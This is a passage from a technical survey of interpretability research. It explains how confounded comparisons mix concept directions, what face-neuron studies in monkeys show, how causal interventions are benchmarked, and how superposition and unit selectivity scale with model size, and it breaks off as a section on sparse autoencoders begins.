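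A researcher compares Labradors with random images, of which 10 percent show dogs of other breeds. The Labrador average is $d + l$. The average of the random images contains $0.1\,d$, plus traces of hundreds of other things that are too small to matter. The difference is

$$w = (d + l) - 0.1\,d = l + 0.9\,d$$

If the researcher uses only other dogs as the comparison, their average contains all of $d$, and the difference is just $l$. Images score as follows along the two directions:

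| Image | Compared with random images | Compared with other dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Labrador | 1.9 | 1 |
| Poodle | 0.9 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 0 |

The direction from random images, $w$, lies 42 degrees from the Labrador direction and 48 degrees from the dog direction, so it reflects being a dog nearly as much as being a Labrador. It still classifies perfectly, because a threshold of 1.4 separates Labradors from everything else. But it is less suitable for removing a property, which researchers often do by subtracting an activation's component along the property's direction. Subtracting the component along $w$ from a poodle's activation removes 45 percent of its dog component, so an experiment meant to remove only the Labrador property also damages the representation of poodles.

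Training can produce the same mixture without a researcher subtracting averages. An image classifier might have a thousand equally common classes, a hundred of them dog breeds, and begin by giving every class the same probability. The first correction to the weights of its "Labrador" output is then proportional to the average activation for Labradors minus the average for all images, which is again about $l + 0.9\,d$. Later corrections come mostly from mistakes, such as confusing poodles with Labradors, and these corrections reduce the dog part. If the training images include no other dogs, the network can't make such mistakes and the dog part stays.

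### Grass

Grass is different because a Labrador has to be a dog but doesn't have to stand on a lawn. The arithmetic is the same, though. For a property $B$ with its own direction, the amount that leaks into the direction for $A$ is

$$P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A)$$

which is the share of the positive examples that have $B$ minus the share of the negative examples that do. For "dog" this was 1 minus 0.1. Suppose 60 percent of the Labrador photographs show grass, compared with 10 percent of the random images. The direction becomes $l + 0.9\,d + 0.5\,g$, where $g$ is the direction for grass. An empty lawn scores 0.5 and a poodle on grass scores 1.4, the value of the threshold that worked before.

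Using other dogs as negatives cancels the dog part, but if 40 percent of them are on grass, $0.2\,g$ remains. The coefficient of $g$ is negative when a larger share of the negatives than of the positives is on grass.

Regression on several properties at once removes these leaks if the properties vary separately across the images. The researcher labels every image for Labrador, dog and grass, and fits the activations as a sum of one vector for each label, plus a constant. The vector for "Labrador" then describes how the activations change when an image goes from another breed to a Labrador while the grass stays the same. Labradors and grass can occur in all four combinations. Labradors and dogs can occur in only three, since every Labrador is a dog, but three are enough to estimate both vectors.

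If every dog in the data is a Labrador, the "Labrador" and "dog" labels are identical, and regression can recover only the sum $l + d$. A probe trained on this data to output 1 for Labradors and 0 for everything else could use $l$, $d$ or any mixture whose weights add up to 1. If it also has to keep its weights small, it will use half of each and give a poodle 0.5. More photographs of the same kind wouldn't separate the two properties, and a network trained on such photographs may itself have merged the properties into one feature.

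When two properties occur together with only a few exceptions, regression can estimate their separate effects, but the estimates are unreliable. If only five photographs show a dog that isn't a Labrador, the estimate depends on whatever else those five have in common. Regression also can't correct for a property that nobody labeled.

### A necktie that brings a moustache

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) reports this leak in concept activation vectors, which are directions that researchers fit to labelled examples of a concept. The study used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes. Its standard method fits one concept at a time. With yes-or-no labels, this method gives half the difference between the two averages, so the Labrador calculation applies directly. Attributes that often occur together, such as "beard"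 and "moustache", got similar directions.

One network turns a photograph into a list of numbers and draws a new photograph from that list. When researchers added the "necktie" direction to the numbers, the person in the new picture got a tie, but also a moustache and glasses.

Their remedy fits all the directions together and penalizes any two that are not at right angles. With the new direction, the tie appeared largely without the extras. A moderate penalty made the directions almost perfectly perpendicular. On average, it hardly changed how well they separated images with and without each attribute, though separation got worse for "young" and improved for "pale skin". A very large penalty made separation much worse.

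A second experiment measured the damage from removing a mixed direction. The researchers stamped a date on 40 percent of the photographs of blond people and 0.5 percent of the others, so that a classifier for blond hair would learn to rely on the stamp. They then put a white box in half of the stamped photographs and a tenth of the unstamped ones. Removing the ordinary "timestamp" direction slightly improved accuracy on photographs that all had stamps but clearly lowered it on clean ones. Removing the perpendicular direction left the classifier accurate on both.

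But directions at right angles can still be wrong. Suppose the penalty turned the mixed Labrador direction and the dog direction away from each other by 21 degrees each. The "Labrador" direction would still contain 0.36 parts dog to 0.93 parts Labrador. The "dog" direction, which was correct before, would now give a Labrador 0.57 and a poodle 0.93. The real outcome depends on how the penalty balances against the fit to the labels. Some concepts may also overlap inside a network, and forcing their directions apart would then misdescribe the network.

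### Images that excite face neurons

Neuroscientists have asked the same question about neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a region involved in recognising objects. Some of these neurons respond more to faces than to other things. In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) asked whether these neurons respond to faces as such or to visual features that faces usually have.

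A neuron counted as a face neuron if its index for faces against other objects, which has the same form as the class selectivity index, was above 0.5, meaning that it responded on average more than three times as strongly to faces. For each neuron, a program then searched for an image that excited the neuron as much as possible. The program started from noise, showed the monkey a set of generated images, kept those that made the neuron fire most, and varied them. The final images excited face neurons about as much as photographs of faces did. One neuron fired 26 times a second above its background rate for human faces and 64 times for its own generated images.

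People then looked at 39 images made for face neurons and 47 made for neurons that preferred other objects. The generator can't produce realistic photographs, so the researchers also had it redraw real faces as closely as it could.

| Images | Said there was a face | Average rating as a face, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| Faces redrawn by the generator | 84% | 3.1 |
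| Made for face neurons | 19% | 1.6 |
| Made for other neurons | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other objects | 5% | 1.2 |

The redrawn faces show that the generator's style accounts for only part of the low ratings. When people could use any single word to describe the images made for face neurons, they chose "monkey" 14 percent of the time and "face" 4 percent. Bardon and colleagues concluded that the neurons respond to visual features that correlate with faces rather than to the category itself.

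The evidence is strong that faces are not the only things that can excite these neurons. It is less informative about how well the neurons indicate faces in ordinary life, where monkeys never see such images. Among natural images, a face neuron's firing had an average correlation of 0.44 with people's ratings of how face-like the image was. The researchers accept that the neurons may well serve to detect faces. They also note that the raters were human while the neurons were from monkeys, and that a population of neurons might represent the category even if single neurons don't.

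### Eyes without a face, and a face that ought to be there

Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, looked for the features involved using pictures of everyday objects that happen to look like faces. They matched each picture with one of the same kind of object without the illusion. Face-selective sites in the brains of eight monkeys responded more to the illusory faces than to their matches, yet people's ratings of how face-like the pictures looked explained only about 0 to 2 percent of the variation in the responses. When the researchers cut the pictures into quarters and shuffled them, people had more trouble seeing a face, but the neurons still responded more to the illusory-face pictures. Most of this difference came from the quarters with the "eyes", which on their own are just round parts of an object.

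Other categories give similar results. In *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* (2024), Lappe, Bognár and colleagues studied neurons that preferred bodies. For each object that unexpectedly excited one of these neurons, they found the picture of a monkey's body that was most similar in the features that mattered to that neuron, and highlighted what the two pictures shared. The highlighted object parts resembled parts of a monkey. The features are not always simple. In *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues found that a cell's responses to non-face objects predicted how strongly it preferred faces, but that colour and simple shape did not account for this.

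*The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* (Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone, 2020) used photographs edited so that the same object appeared twice, once above a body and once elsewhere. Face neurons in two monkeys responded more to the object above the body, where a face would normally be. Shared features can't explain this result. The neurons responded much less to bodies than to faces, and adding a body below a real face made no difference. The body mattered only when the face was missing or unclear. This is closer to the case of grass, except that the neurons use the context selectively and don't simply add it to their response.

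The features a face neuron responds to also change within a fraction of a second. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, showed monkeys 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects and described each cell's preference as a direction in a space of visual features. For roughly the first 100 milliseconds, a cell's preferred direction was the same for faces and objects, and it pointed towards face-like features. The preference then changed for faces only. In one face region, 62 percent of the cells reversed their response to the main features that separate faces from objects, and new preferences appeared for features that distinguish one face from another.

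So the same cell first helps to detect a broad category and then helps to tell its members apart. Averaging the firing rate over the whole response mixes these two roles, which makes it harder to say what a face neuron represents. The finding also limits the comparison with image classifiers, because a unit in an ordinary classifier gives one set of activations for each photograph and can't switch roles partway through. When Shi and colleagues applied the same analysis to units in AlexNet, the preferred directions for faces and objects agreed.

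*Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex* (van Dyck and Dobs, 2026) points to another difference, this time between human brains and image networks. The study used brain scans of three people who had looked at hundreds of kinds of object, and ranked the categories by how selectively the brain responded to them. It did the same for late layers of image networks, and the two rankings agreed only moderately. A few dimensions, mostly semantic (concerning what an object is), explained the ranking in the brain. Explaining the networks' ranking took more dimensions, and most were visual.

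This seems to contradict the work on monkeys, but a brain scan sums the activity of many neurons, so the result could reflect the kind of population code that Bardon and colleagues did not rule out. The sample is also small, and semantic and visual dimensions are correlated. If the difference holds up, the warning applies more strongly to networks, where a set of units that seems to represent a category is more likely to represent how its members look.

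### Better comparisons

Matched negatives are the most direct remedy, and Sharma and colleagues' pictures are a good model because each pair shows the same kind of object. For Labradors, the match would be another dog in a similar setting. But matched negatives don't test anything outside the matched set, so a direction found by comparing Labradors with other dogs might respond just as strongly to a yellow cow. Using other dogs to find the direction and random images to check it addresses both problems. Negatives can also be matched too closely. If every negative is a short-haired yellow dog with floppy ears, the comparison may exclude most of what makes a Labrador look like one.

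Editing one attribute of an input gives a cleaner comparison, since everything else stays the same. In the example, replacing the lawn behind a Labrador with pavement lowers its score from 2.4 to 1.9, a drop equal to the leak from grass. Arcaro and colleagues made this kind of edit when they placed an object above a body. For nested properties, only some edits are possible. One can turn a Labrador into a poodle and keep the dog, but not remove the dog and keep the Labrador. An editing program may also leave traces that a network responds to. One check, suggested by the redrawn faces, is to run the program on an image without changing the attribute.

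Probes need a further check because they can learn a task themselves instead of reading the answer from the network. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which every word gets a random label and a probe has to predict it. The network doesn't represent these labels, so a probe that does well must have memorised them, and its success on the real task means little. A probe passes if its accuracy is high on the real labels and low on the random ones. But this check doesn't detect whether a probe relies on something that usually occurs with the property. A Labrador probe that relies partly on grass would pass, because grass doesn't help it predict random labels.

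Leaving whole groups out of training is a better test of whether a probe detects a property or only a category that usually occurs with it. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) applies this test to probes that predict the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations. A probe could score well by recognising only the continent and predicting its average position, just as a probe for Labradors can score well by detecting dogs. The paper therefore trains each probe on four continents and tests it on the fifth, using about 32,600 places. It does the same for the years in which historical figures died, leaving out one period at a time. For the earliest and latest periods, the probe has to predict years outside the range it was trained on, so a failure there could mean that the probe extrapolates badly and not that the model lacks the information.

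### Moving Paris to Japan

Besides using these comparisons to test what a direction responds to, researchers can intervene on the direction to test how the network uses it. A precise intervention should change one attribute and leave the others alone. *SAEBench* (2025) gives the example of making a model treat Paris as a city in Japan while it still answers that people there speak French.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, turned this into a test with thousands of cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations. To test a feature for "continent", they run the model on a sentence about Tokyo and record the feature's value. They copy it into a run on "Paris is in the continent of" and check whether the answer changes to "Asia". Then they do the same with a prompt about the language spoken in Paris, where the answer should still be "French". The first kind of success is the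 Cause score and the second, averaged over the other attributes, is the Iso score:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

An intervention that does nothing would get about 50 percent, because it fails to change anything but also leaves everything intact. The results for Llama2-7B, an open language model from 2023, have to be read against that figure:

| How the method chooses what to copy | New entities | New prompts |
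|---|---|---|
| Directions trained to change one attribute and keep the others | 60.1% | 65.6% |
| Directions trained only to change one attribute | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Single units, trained to change one and keep the others | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Single units, trained only to change one | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Directions from a probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| The whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |

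The units here are entries of the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. The probe's directions predicted an attribute, but copying them worked about as well as doing nothing. Training on both goals helped because it provided matched examples of what should not change. Without those examples, the feature for "continent" also changed the time zone 62 percent of the time.

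Country and language were still hard to separate, which is unsurprising because they are closely correlated. Latitude and longitude were also hard to separate, though they are much less correlated and share only the form of their answers. Language and continent could be separated. A failure to separate two attributes therefore does not prove that the model confuses things that occur together. The result can also depend on the layer. For "country", the Iso score rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

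When attributes are nested, a model that reasons consistently should change the broader one if the narrower one requires it. For example, if it moves Paris to Japan, it should also move Paris to Asia. The Iso score counts the change of continent as a failure, so a low score for a narrow attribute may partly reflect a sensible inference by the model. Swapping France for Spain, or one dog breed for another, avoids the problem because the broader category stays the same.

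*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) separated the position of a multiple-choice answer from its letter. In a standard question with options A to D, the fourth answer is always D, so position and letter never vary separately, and the researchers therefore randomised the letters. Copying the position feature from one question to another should then produce whatever letter stands in that position in the second question, whereas copying the letter feature should produce the letter from the first question. On school science questions, trained directions for position gave the predicted answer 88 percent of the time in the best layer of Gemma-2 2B and 84 percent in Llama-3.1 8B. Selected single units reached 80 and 82 percent, and sparse autoencoder latents 70 and 67 percent.

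City attributes remain harder in these newer models. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) reports results by layer for "country" in Llama-3.1 8B. The best score was 63.0 percent, from a method that divides the activation space into regions. Selected units scored 60.4 percent and sparse autoencoder latents 57.6 percent. In the last layers, the scores for selected units and latents both fell to about 50.5 percent, roughly what an intervention with no effect would score.

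Most of these methods need a list of correct answers for every swap. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, replaced that list with a rule. The researcher lists the possible answers and states when a swap should change the model's answer. If the prompt asks about the chosen attribute, the target is the model's own answer for the other city. Otherwise, the target is the model's original answer. On the tasks from Mueller and colleagues, this performed about as well as training on correct answers. The training goal therefore includes isolation, but only for attributes that the prompts ask about. If no prompt mentions the time zone, training doesn't penalize changes to it, and the test doesn't detect them.

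## Why one unit often carries several properties, and what scale changes

The InceptionV1 unit that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars is puzzling because separate units would seem to work better for recognising both cats and cars. The best-known explanation is superposition. A layer with fewer units than useful features can still represent them all by giving them slightly overlapping directions, so that each unit responds to several features.

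### Three features in two units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in networks so small that the true features are known. The input is a list $x$ of feature values. Each value is 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A table of weights $W$ squeezes the list into a smaller number of hidden units, and the same table, with rows and columns swapped, expands it again:

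$$h = Wx \qquad\qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

Training reduces the squared difference between $x'$ and $x$, with each feature's error weighted by its importance. Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$.

With three equally important features that are rarely active and only two hidden units, the best solution spaces the three directions evenly, at 120 degrees to each other:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
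|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Unit B | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

To read a feature, the network multiplies the two activations by that feature's weights, adds the results and replaces a negative sum with zero. If $b$ is zero and an active feature has the value 1, the readings are:

| Active features | Sums for features 1, 2 and 3 | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
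| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature lowers the other two sums, so the ReLU removes the error. Two active features interfere with each other, and both come out as 0.5. Three active features cancel out completely.

Each of the three features has its own direction, but both units carry more than one feature. Rotating the arrangement doesn't change this. For a unit to carry only feature 1, the directions of the other two features would both have to be perpendicular to that unit's axis. In a plane, that would require them to lie on the same line, but they are 120 degrees apart.

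### When sharing is worth the errors

Sharing pays if the features are rarely active together. Suppose each of the three features is active with probability $p$, independently of the others, and always has the value 1 when active. The network could give two features a unit each and always guess the average for the third. It could give one feature its own unit and put the other two in opposite directions along the second. Or it could use the three directions at 120 degrees. The expected squared errors are:

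| Probability that a feature is active | One feature left out, $p(1-p)$ | One opposite pair, $2p^2$ | Three directions, $1.5p^2(1+p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 | 0.00015 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0165 |
| 1/3 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Below a probability of one third, sharing is better, and for very rare features it is better by a factor of more than 60. Above one third, leaving a feature out is better. Without the ReLU, sharing would never be better, because the readings of −0.5 would count as errors even when only one feature was active.

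Whether two features should share a unit also depends on their relative importance. If only one unit is available and one feature is a tenth as important as the other, then by the same arithmetic sharing is better only when each is active in less than about 8 percent of inputs. Otherwise the unit should represent only the more important feature. Elhage and colleagues trained networks for this case over a range of importance and sparsity, and found sharp boundaries between ignoring a feature, storing it in a shared unit and giving it its own unit.

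With five features of decreasing importance and two hidden units, the network represented only the two most important features when all five were always active. When each feature was active 20 percent of the time, the network represented four, as two opposite pairs. At 10 percent, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are only 72 degrees apart, so an active feature also produces false positive values in its neighbours' outputs. The ReLU removes only negative values, so the network also learned a slightly negative bias $b$ to reduce these false readings.

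The hidden units in these networks are linear, so nothing encourages a feature to line up with a unit. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained a version with a ReLU in the hidden layer, using ten features of decreasing importance and five hidden units. They trained a thousand networks for each case shown and kept the one with the lowest error.

| How often each feature is active | Units with one feature | Units with several | Features represented |
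|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 20–50% | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 15% | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 12% | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 5–8% | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 4% or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

One layer can therefore contain both monosemantic and polysemantic units, and the most important features are the last to share a unit. In the last row, each feature corresponds to a different pair of units. The compound-word units in language models looked similar, in that each fired for unrelated phrases, but several of them together identified "social security".

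The networks described so far only copy features from input to output, and the version with a hidden ReLU avoids using it whenever possible. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature, which requires the hidden ReLU, and found that these networks can use superposition too. They acknowledge that it is still unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

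### Features that occur together

Real features are not independent. Fur, ears and eyes tend to appear in the same photographs, as do windows and doors, while some things almost never appear together. Elhage and colleagues used sets of features that were always active at the same time to imitate things that appear together, and sets in which only one feature could be active at a time to imitate things that don't.

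Features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions along the same line, where they could not interfere. This fits the unit that responds to cats and cars, since a small patch of a photograph rarely shows both. It would also make units more likely to combine unrelated features than related ones, the opposite of grouping by similarity.

Features that always occurred together ended up with perpendicular directions when there was room, and with directions side by side when there wasn't. With still less room, they merged. Two merged features $a$ and $b$ share one direction, which carries their sum, and the network discards their difference. If $a$ is 0.8 and $b$ is 0.2, the network reconstructs both as 0.5.

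How much correlated features merge depends on sparsity. When two units represented three pairs of correlated features, no pair merged if features were active less than about 5 percent of the time. One pair merged at 5 to 15 percent, two at 15 to 20 percent, and all three above about 25 percent.

Merging is one way a unit or direction could come to represent a broad category. If floppy ears and fur nearly always appear together, a network with room for only one feature would represent something like "furry and floppy-eared", which is close to "dog". Under superposition, a researcher can still hope to recover the separate features. In the three-feature example, each feature has its own direction, even though none has a unit to itself. After a merger, the layer no longer contains the difference between the two features, so no method can find it there.

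### Mixed units without superposition

A unit can be polysemantic even when the layer has enough units for all its features. If two features have perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the axes of two units, both units respond to both features, but the features don't interfere with each other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, therefore defines superposition by the directions of the features rather than by the behaviour of units. The directions must overlap, and the features must still be recoverable with enough accuracy.

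That second condition depends on how the unit is read. When one unit represents two features in opposite directions, a ReLU recovers almost all the variation in each as the features become rarer, but the best linear method recovers only half. A linear probe can therefore underestimate what a mixed unit carries.

Learning speed is another cause of mixed units. Jarvis and colleagues found that units shared between contexts learn faster than separate ones, even when there are enough units for every context. A unit can therefore look polysemantic because of a shortage of space, a rotation or learning speed, and the inputs that activate it most strongly aren't enough to identify the cause.

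### A budget for clean units

Dravid and colleagues argue that superposition persists with scale because larger networks have more units but also represent more features. Their mathematical model ranks features by importance, with rank 1 the most important, and gives each feature $r$ an isolation score $s_r$. For the unit that carries the feature most cleanly, the score is the variance that the feature causes in the unit's activation divided by the variance from everything else. A score of 3 means that the feature accounts for three quarters of the variance. A score above 1 means that it accounts for more than half, which can be true of only one feature per unit.

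The model assumes that training divides up a limited amount of isolation so as to maximise

$$\sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

where $w_r$ is the feature's importance, $N$ is the number of units and $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm reflects diminishing returns. Under the model's assumptions, seeing the unit's activation leaves a fraction $1/(1+s_r)$ of the variance in the feature unexplained. Raising $s_r$ from 0 to 1 halves that fraction, while raising it from 9 to 10 only lowers it from 10 to 9.1 percent. The budget is proportional to $N$ because the total variance of a layer's activations is roughly proportional to its number of units.

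At the best division, moving a little isolation from one feature to another gains nothing, so $w_r/(1+s_r)$ is the same for every feature with any isolation. If importance falls with rank as $r^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ is greater than 1, this gives

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1$$

up to a cutoff rank $r_0$, and zero beyond it. Features past the cutoff are not necessarily missing. They may be spread thinly over many units.

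For $\beta = 2$ and $\kappa = 1$, the budget gives a cutoff of $r_0 = 1 + \sqrt N$. The table shows the effect of doubling the number of units. A feature counts as cleanly isolated if its score is at least 3.

| | 10,000 units | 20,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the feature ranked 10th | 101 | 202 |
| Score of the feature ranked 60th | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Score of the feature ranked 120th | 0 | 0.4 |
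| Score of the feature ranked 200th | 0 | 0 |
| Cleanly isolated features | 50 | 71 |
| Their number as a share of units | 0.50% | 0.36% |

When the number of units $N$ doubles, the number of isolated features grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. In general, it grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. Most of the extra isolation goes to features that were already clean. The model therefore predicts that a growing number of units will become more selective, while the average isolation left for each of the other units will shrink.

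### Units that recur across models

Isolation scores can't be measured in a real network because nobody has a list of its features. Dravid and colleagues reasoned that a unit dominated by one important feature should have a counterpart in other networks trained on similar data, whereas each network would mix its less important features differently. They ran two models on the same text of about 10 million tokens and correlated the activations of every unit in one with those of every unit in the other. If two units each correlated most strongly with the other, they counted as a match, and the researchers call such units Rosetta Neurons.

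The language models came from four families and had between about 100 million and 30 billion parameters, and 40,000 to 2 million units. The number of matched units grew as a power of the total number of units, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7, so doubling the total multiplied the number of matched units by about 1.4 to 1.6. Image models with up to 5 billion parameters had exponents in the same range.

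Larger models in different families also differ in how they were trained. A smaller experiment removed this problem by comparing pairs of Pythia models with the same size, data and amount of training, but different random seeds:

| Units in each model | Matched units | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

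The largest model has 32 times as many units as the smallest but only 10 times as many matches. Untrained models of the same sizes had between 51 and 143 matches with no clear trend, so the increase is not just a product of having more units to choose from. Shuffling one model's inputs, so that the two models' activations no longer referred to the same text, also removed the trend.

The growth law is well supported, but the evidence for its explanation is weaker. Dravid and colleagues did not measure $\beta$ separately, so the theory could fit any exponent below 1 with some value of $\beta$. Exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 require $\beta$ to be between about 1.4 and 2. Their simulations also start from the isolation scores that the theory predicts, so they test whether matching can recover those scores, not whether training produces them.

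Networks may not all mix features differently. In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, features that rarely occurred together tended to be represented along the same line. Two networks that learn from the same data may therefore combine the same unrelated features, and their mixed units would then match. Conversely, a unit with one clear role in one network may have no counterpart in another.

### Whether matched units are more selective

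Dravid and colleagues tested the predicted split with several indirect measures. In language models, they compared each unit's output weights with the directions for every token in the vocabulary and calculated the excess kurtosis of the results. A high value means the unit strongly affects the prediction of a few tokens. The average rose with model size for matched units and stayed near zero for unmatched ones. In image models, they used an AI model to check whether each unit's top 20 images shared a single visual feature. The share that passed rose with model size among matched units and fell among unmatched ones.

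Both measures have known faults. The first looks at the tokens a unit promotes, which can be few even if many different inputs activate it. Kurtosis of the activations themselves gave the same trend, but it can also be high for a unit with two unrelated triggers. The image test uses only the strongest inputs. Dravid and colleagues accept that these measures are stand-ins for monosemanticity and should be read as trends across groups of units. The measures show most clearly that matched units become narrower with scale. They are less informative about whether the unmatched units are truly polysemantic, and that conclusion would be hard to reconcile with Cammarata's estimate that most unit "poles" in one large model have one main function.

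In Pythia-160M, switching off 2,672 matched units, about 7 percent of all units, damaged the model's predictions much more than switching off the same number of unmatched units from the same layers.

Matched units also become more specialised in subject as models grow. Dravid and colleagues looked at the documents containing each unit's 20 strongest inputs. Relative to how common each subject is in the data, the matched units' strongest inputs in larger models came more from computer code and mathematics and less from general prose and conversation. Random unmatched units showed no such shift. This agrees with the theory if features of code and mathematics rank lower in importance, so that only larger models have room to isolate them.

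### A JavaScript unit

In the clearest example, Dravid and colleagues used a matched unit halfway through Pythia-6.9B to find JavaScript in a collection of code in six programming languages. They averaged the unit's activation over each function and picked the functions with the highest averages until they had about 16 million tokens, the amount of JavaScript in the collection. They did the same with an unmatched unit from the same layer.

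| Method | F1 score for JavaScript |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.06 |
| Unmatched unit | 0.09 |
| Word statistics learned from JavaScript examples | 0.83 |
| Asking the whole model to name the language | 0.98 |
| Matched unit | 0.98 |

The unmatched unit was chosen because its strongest inputs in another collection of text had also looked like JavaScript, and it had the highest average activation on them among the unmatched candidates. But it also fired on PHP and other website code.

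The matched unit distinguishes JavaScript from Python, Java, Go, Ruby and PHP. The test doesn't show how it responds to TypeScript, which is very similar to JavaScript, or to ordinary text about JavaScript. Knowing in advance how much JavaScript there was to find also raised the F1 score. The experiment shows that a matched unit can be this selective, but it included only one unit of each kind, so it can't establish how selective matched units usually are.

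### When each group gets its own units

Whether features share a unit depends on what the network has to compute, as well as on the features' importance and sparsity. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, trained networks on artificial data with 25 groups. Of the 60 input numbers, 25 indicated the group, 25 were possible clues to the answer, and ten were irrelevant. Only one clue mattered in each group, and it was different for every group. The networks had one hidden layer of 4,096 units and received no group labels.

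A similar task would be estimating a dog's age from a photograph if Labradors' muzzles turned grey with age and poodles' coats faded. A unit that measures muzzle greyness would be useful only for Labradors, so its weights should combine "is a Labrador" with "has a grey muzzle".

Many units developed such weights. Abedsoltan and colleagues called a unit specialised if its weights pointed almost entirely towards one group's indicator and clue. They then checked whether more than half of the unit's squared activation came from that group. The table gives results for four activation functions, and the last two multiply two weighted sums together. The final column is for a second task with 50 groups, whose indicators and clues could overlap.

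| Activation function | Specialised, of active units | Of these, mainly active for their group | Both, 25 groups | Both, 50 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16% | 66% | 10% | 22% |
| GELU | 78% | 46% | 36% | 49% |
| ReGLU | 44% | 96% | 42% | 75% |
| SwiGLU | 58% | 72% | 41% | 27% |

Units with randomly oriented weights almost never counted as specialised. But a unit with specialised weights can still fire for other groups. With GELU, more than half of the specialised units in the first task got most of their activation from groups other than their own. "Mainly active" is also a weak criterion, since a unit could meet it with 49 percent of its activation coming from other groups.

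Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified version of the task, every unit aligns with a single group early in training. The proof requires very small starting weights, unlimited data and a different clue for each group. A unit's random starting direction decides which group it aligns with, and all groups are equally likely, so the layer needs enough units for every group to get one by chance. For 25 groups, 196 units give at least a 99 percent chance that every group gets one.

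The advantage of specialisation depends on the number of groups. A method that learns a single set of important directions for all inputs did about as well as the networks with one or two groups, but needed much more data to reach the same accuracy with 10 or 50. A second proof explains this gap by showing that a network with specialised units can learn the task from a number of examples that is polynomial in the number of groups, while the other method needs a number that grows faster than any polynomial. The proof shows that a suitable network exists and that fitting the data well would find it, but not that ordinary training does.

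These results are compatible with the theory of superposition, because a layer with 4,096 units has plenty of room for 50 groups. Together, the studies suggest that units specialise when there are many groups, each group needs its own calculation and the layer has units to spare. Sharing units is better when features are rare and units are scarce, or when the groups need the same calculation. If a grey muzzle indicated age in every breed, one unit for all dogs could replace a hundred breed-specific units, and according to the analysis by Jarvis and colleagues, it would also learn faster.

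### Polysemanticity by depth

If deeper layers represent more features, they might contain more mixed units. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, report such a trend in ResNet-50. For each channel, they sorted the 50 image patches that activated it most into two to five clusters. Their polysemanticity index is high if the clusters are well separated, match different class labels and are easy to name. The median score in the last of the network's four main blocks was higher than the scores of three quarters of the channels in the block before it.

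The evidence for a general trend is weak. It comes from two blocks of one network, and the ranking of channels changed substantially when the researchers used 40 patches instead of 50 (the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.4). They rotated the data to estimate the separation expected by chance, but rotation preserves all distances between patches, so it can't produce a chance level. Patches from later layers also cover more of the photograph, so they are more likely to show whole objects, which are easier to match with a class and to name.

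The index could also score a broad unit as mixed. If a unit responds to all dogs, the patches that activate it most strongly might form one cluster of beagles and another of poodles, each with its own label. One channel that fired consistently for dog faces got a fairly low score because its clusters differed mainly in pose, but a unit whose top images fell into distinct breeds would be a harder test.

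Dravid and colleagues found no consistent pattern by depth for matched units either. The matched units were concentrated in early layers in some models, such as Pythia-6.9B, but distributed differently in others.

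## How sparse autoencoders divide broad and specific concepts

A layer may have separate directions for "beagle" and "car" even when one of its units responds to both. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the most common tool for finding such directions without labels. Their latents often respond to recognisable things, but how broad or narrow a latent is depends on the SAE's size and training as well as on the network under study.

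### Encoder, decoder and the price of firing

An SAE takes the activations $x$ of one layer, turns them into the activations $f$ of its latents, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from $f$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

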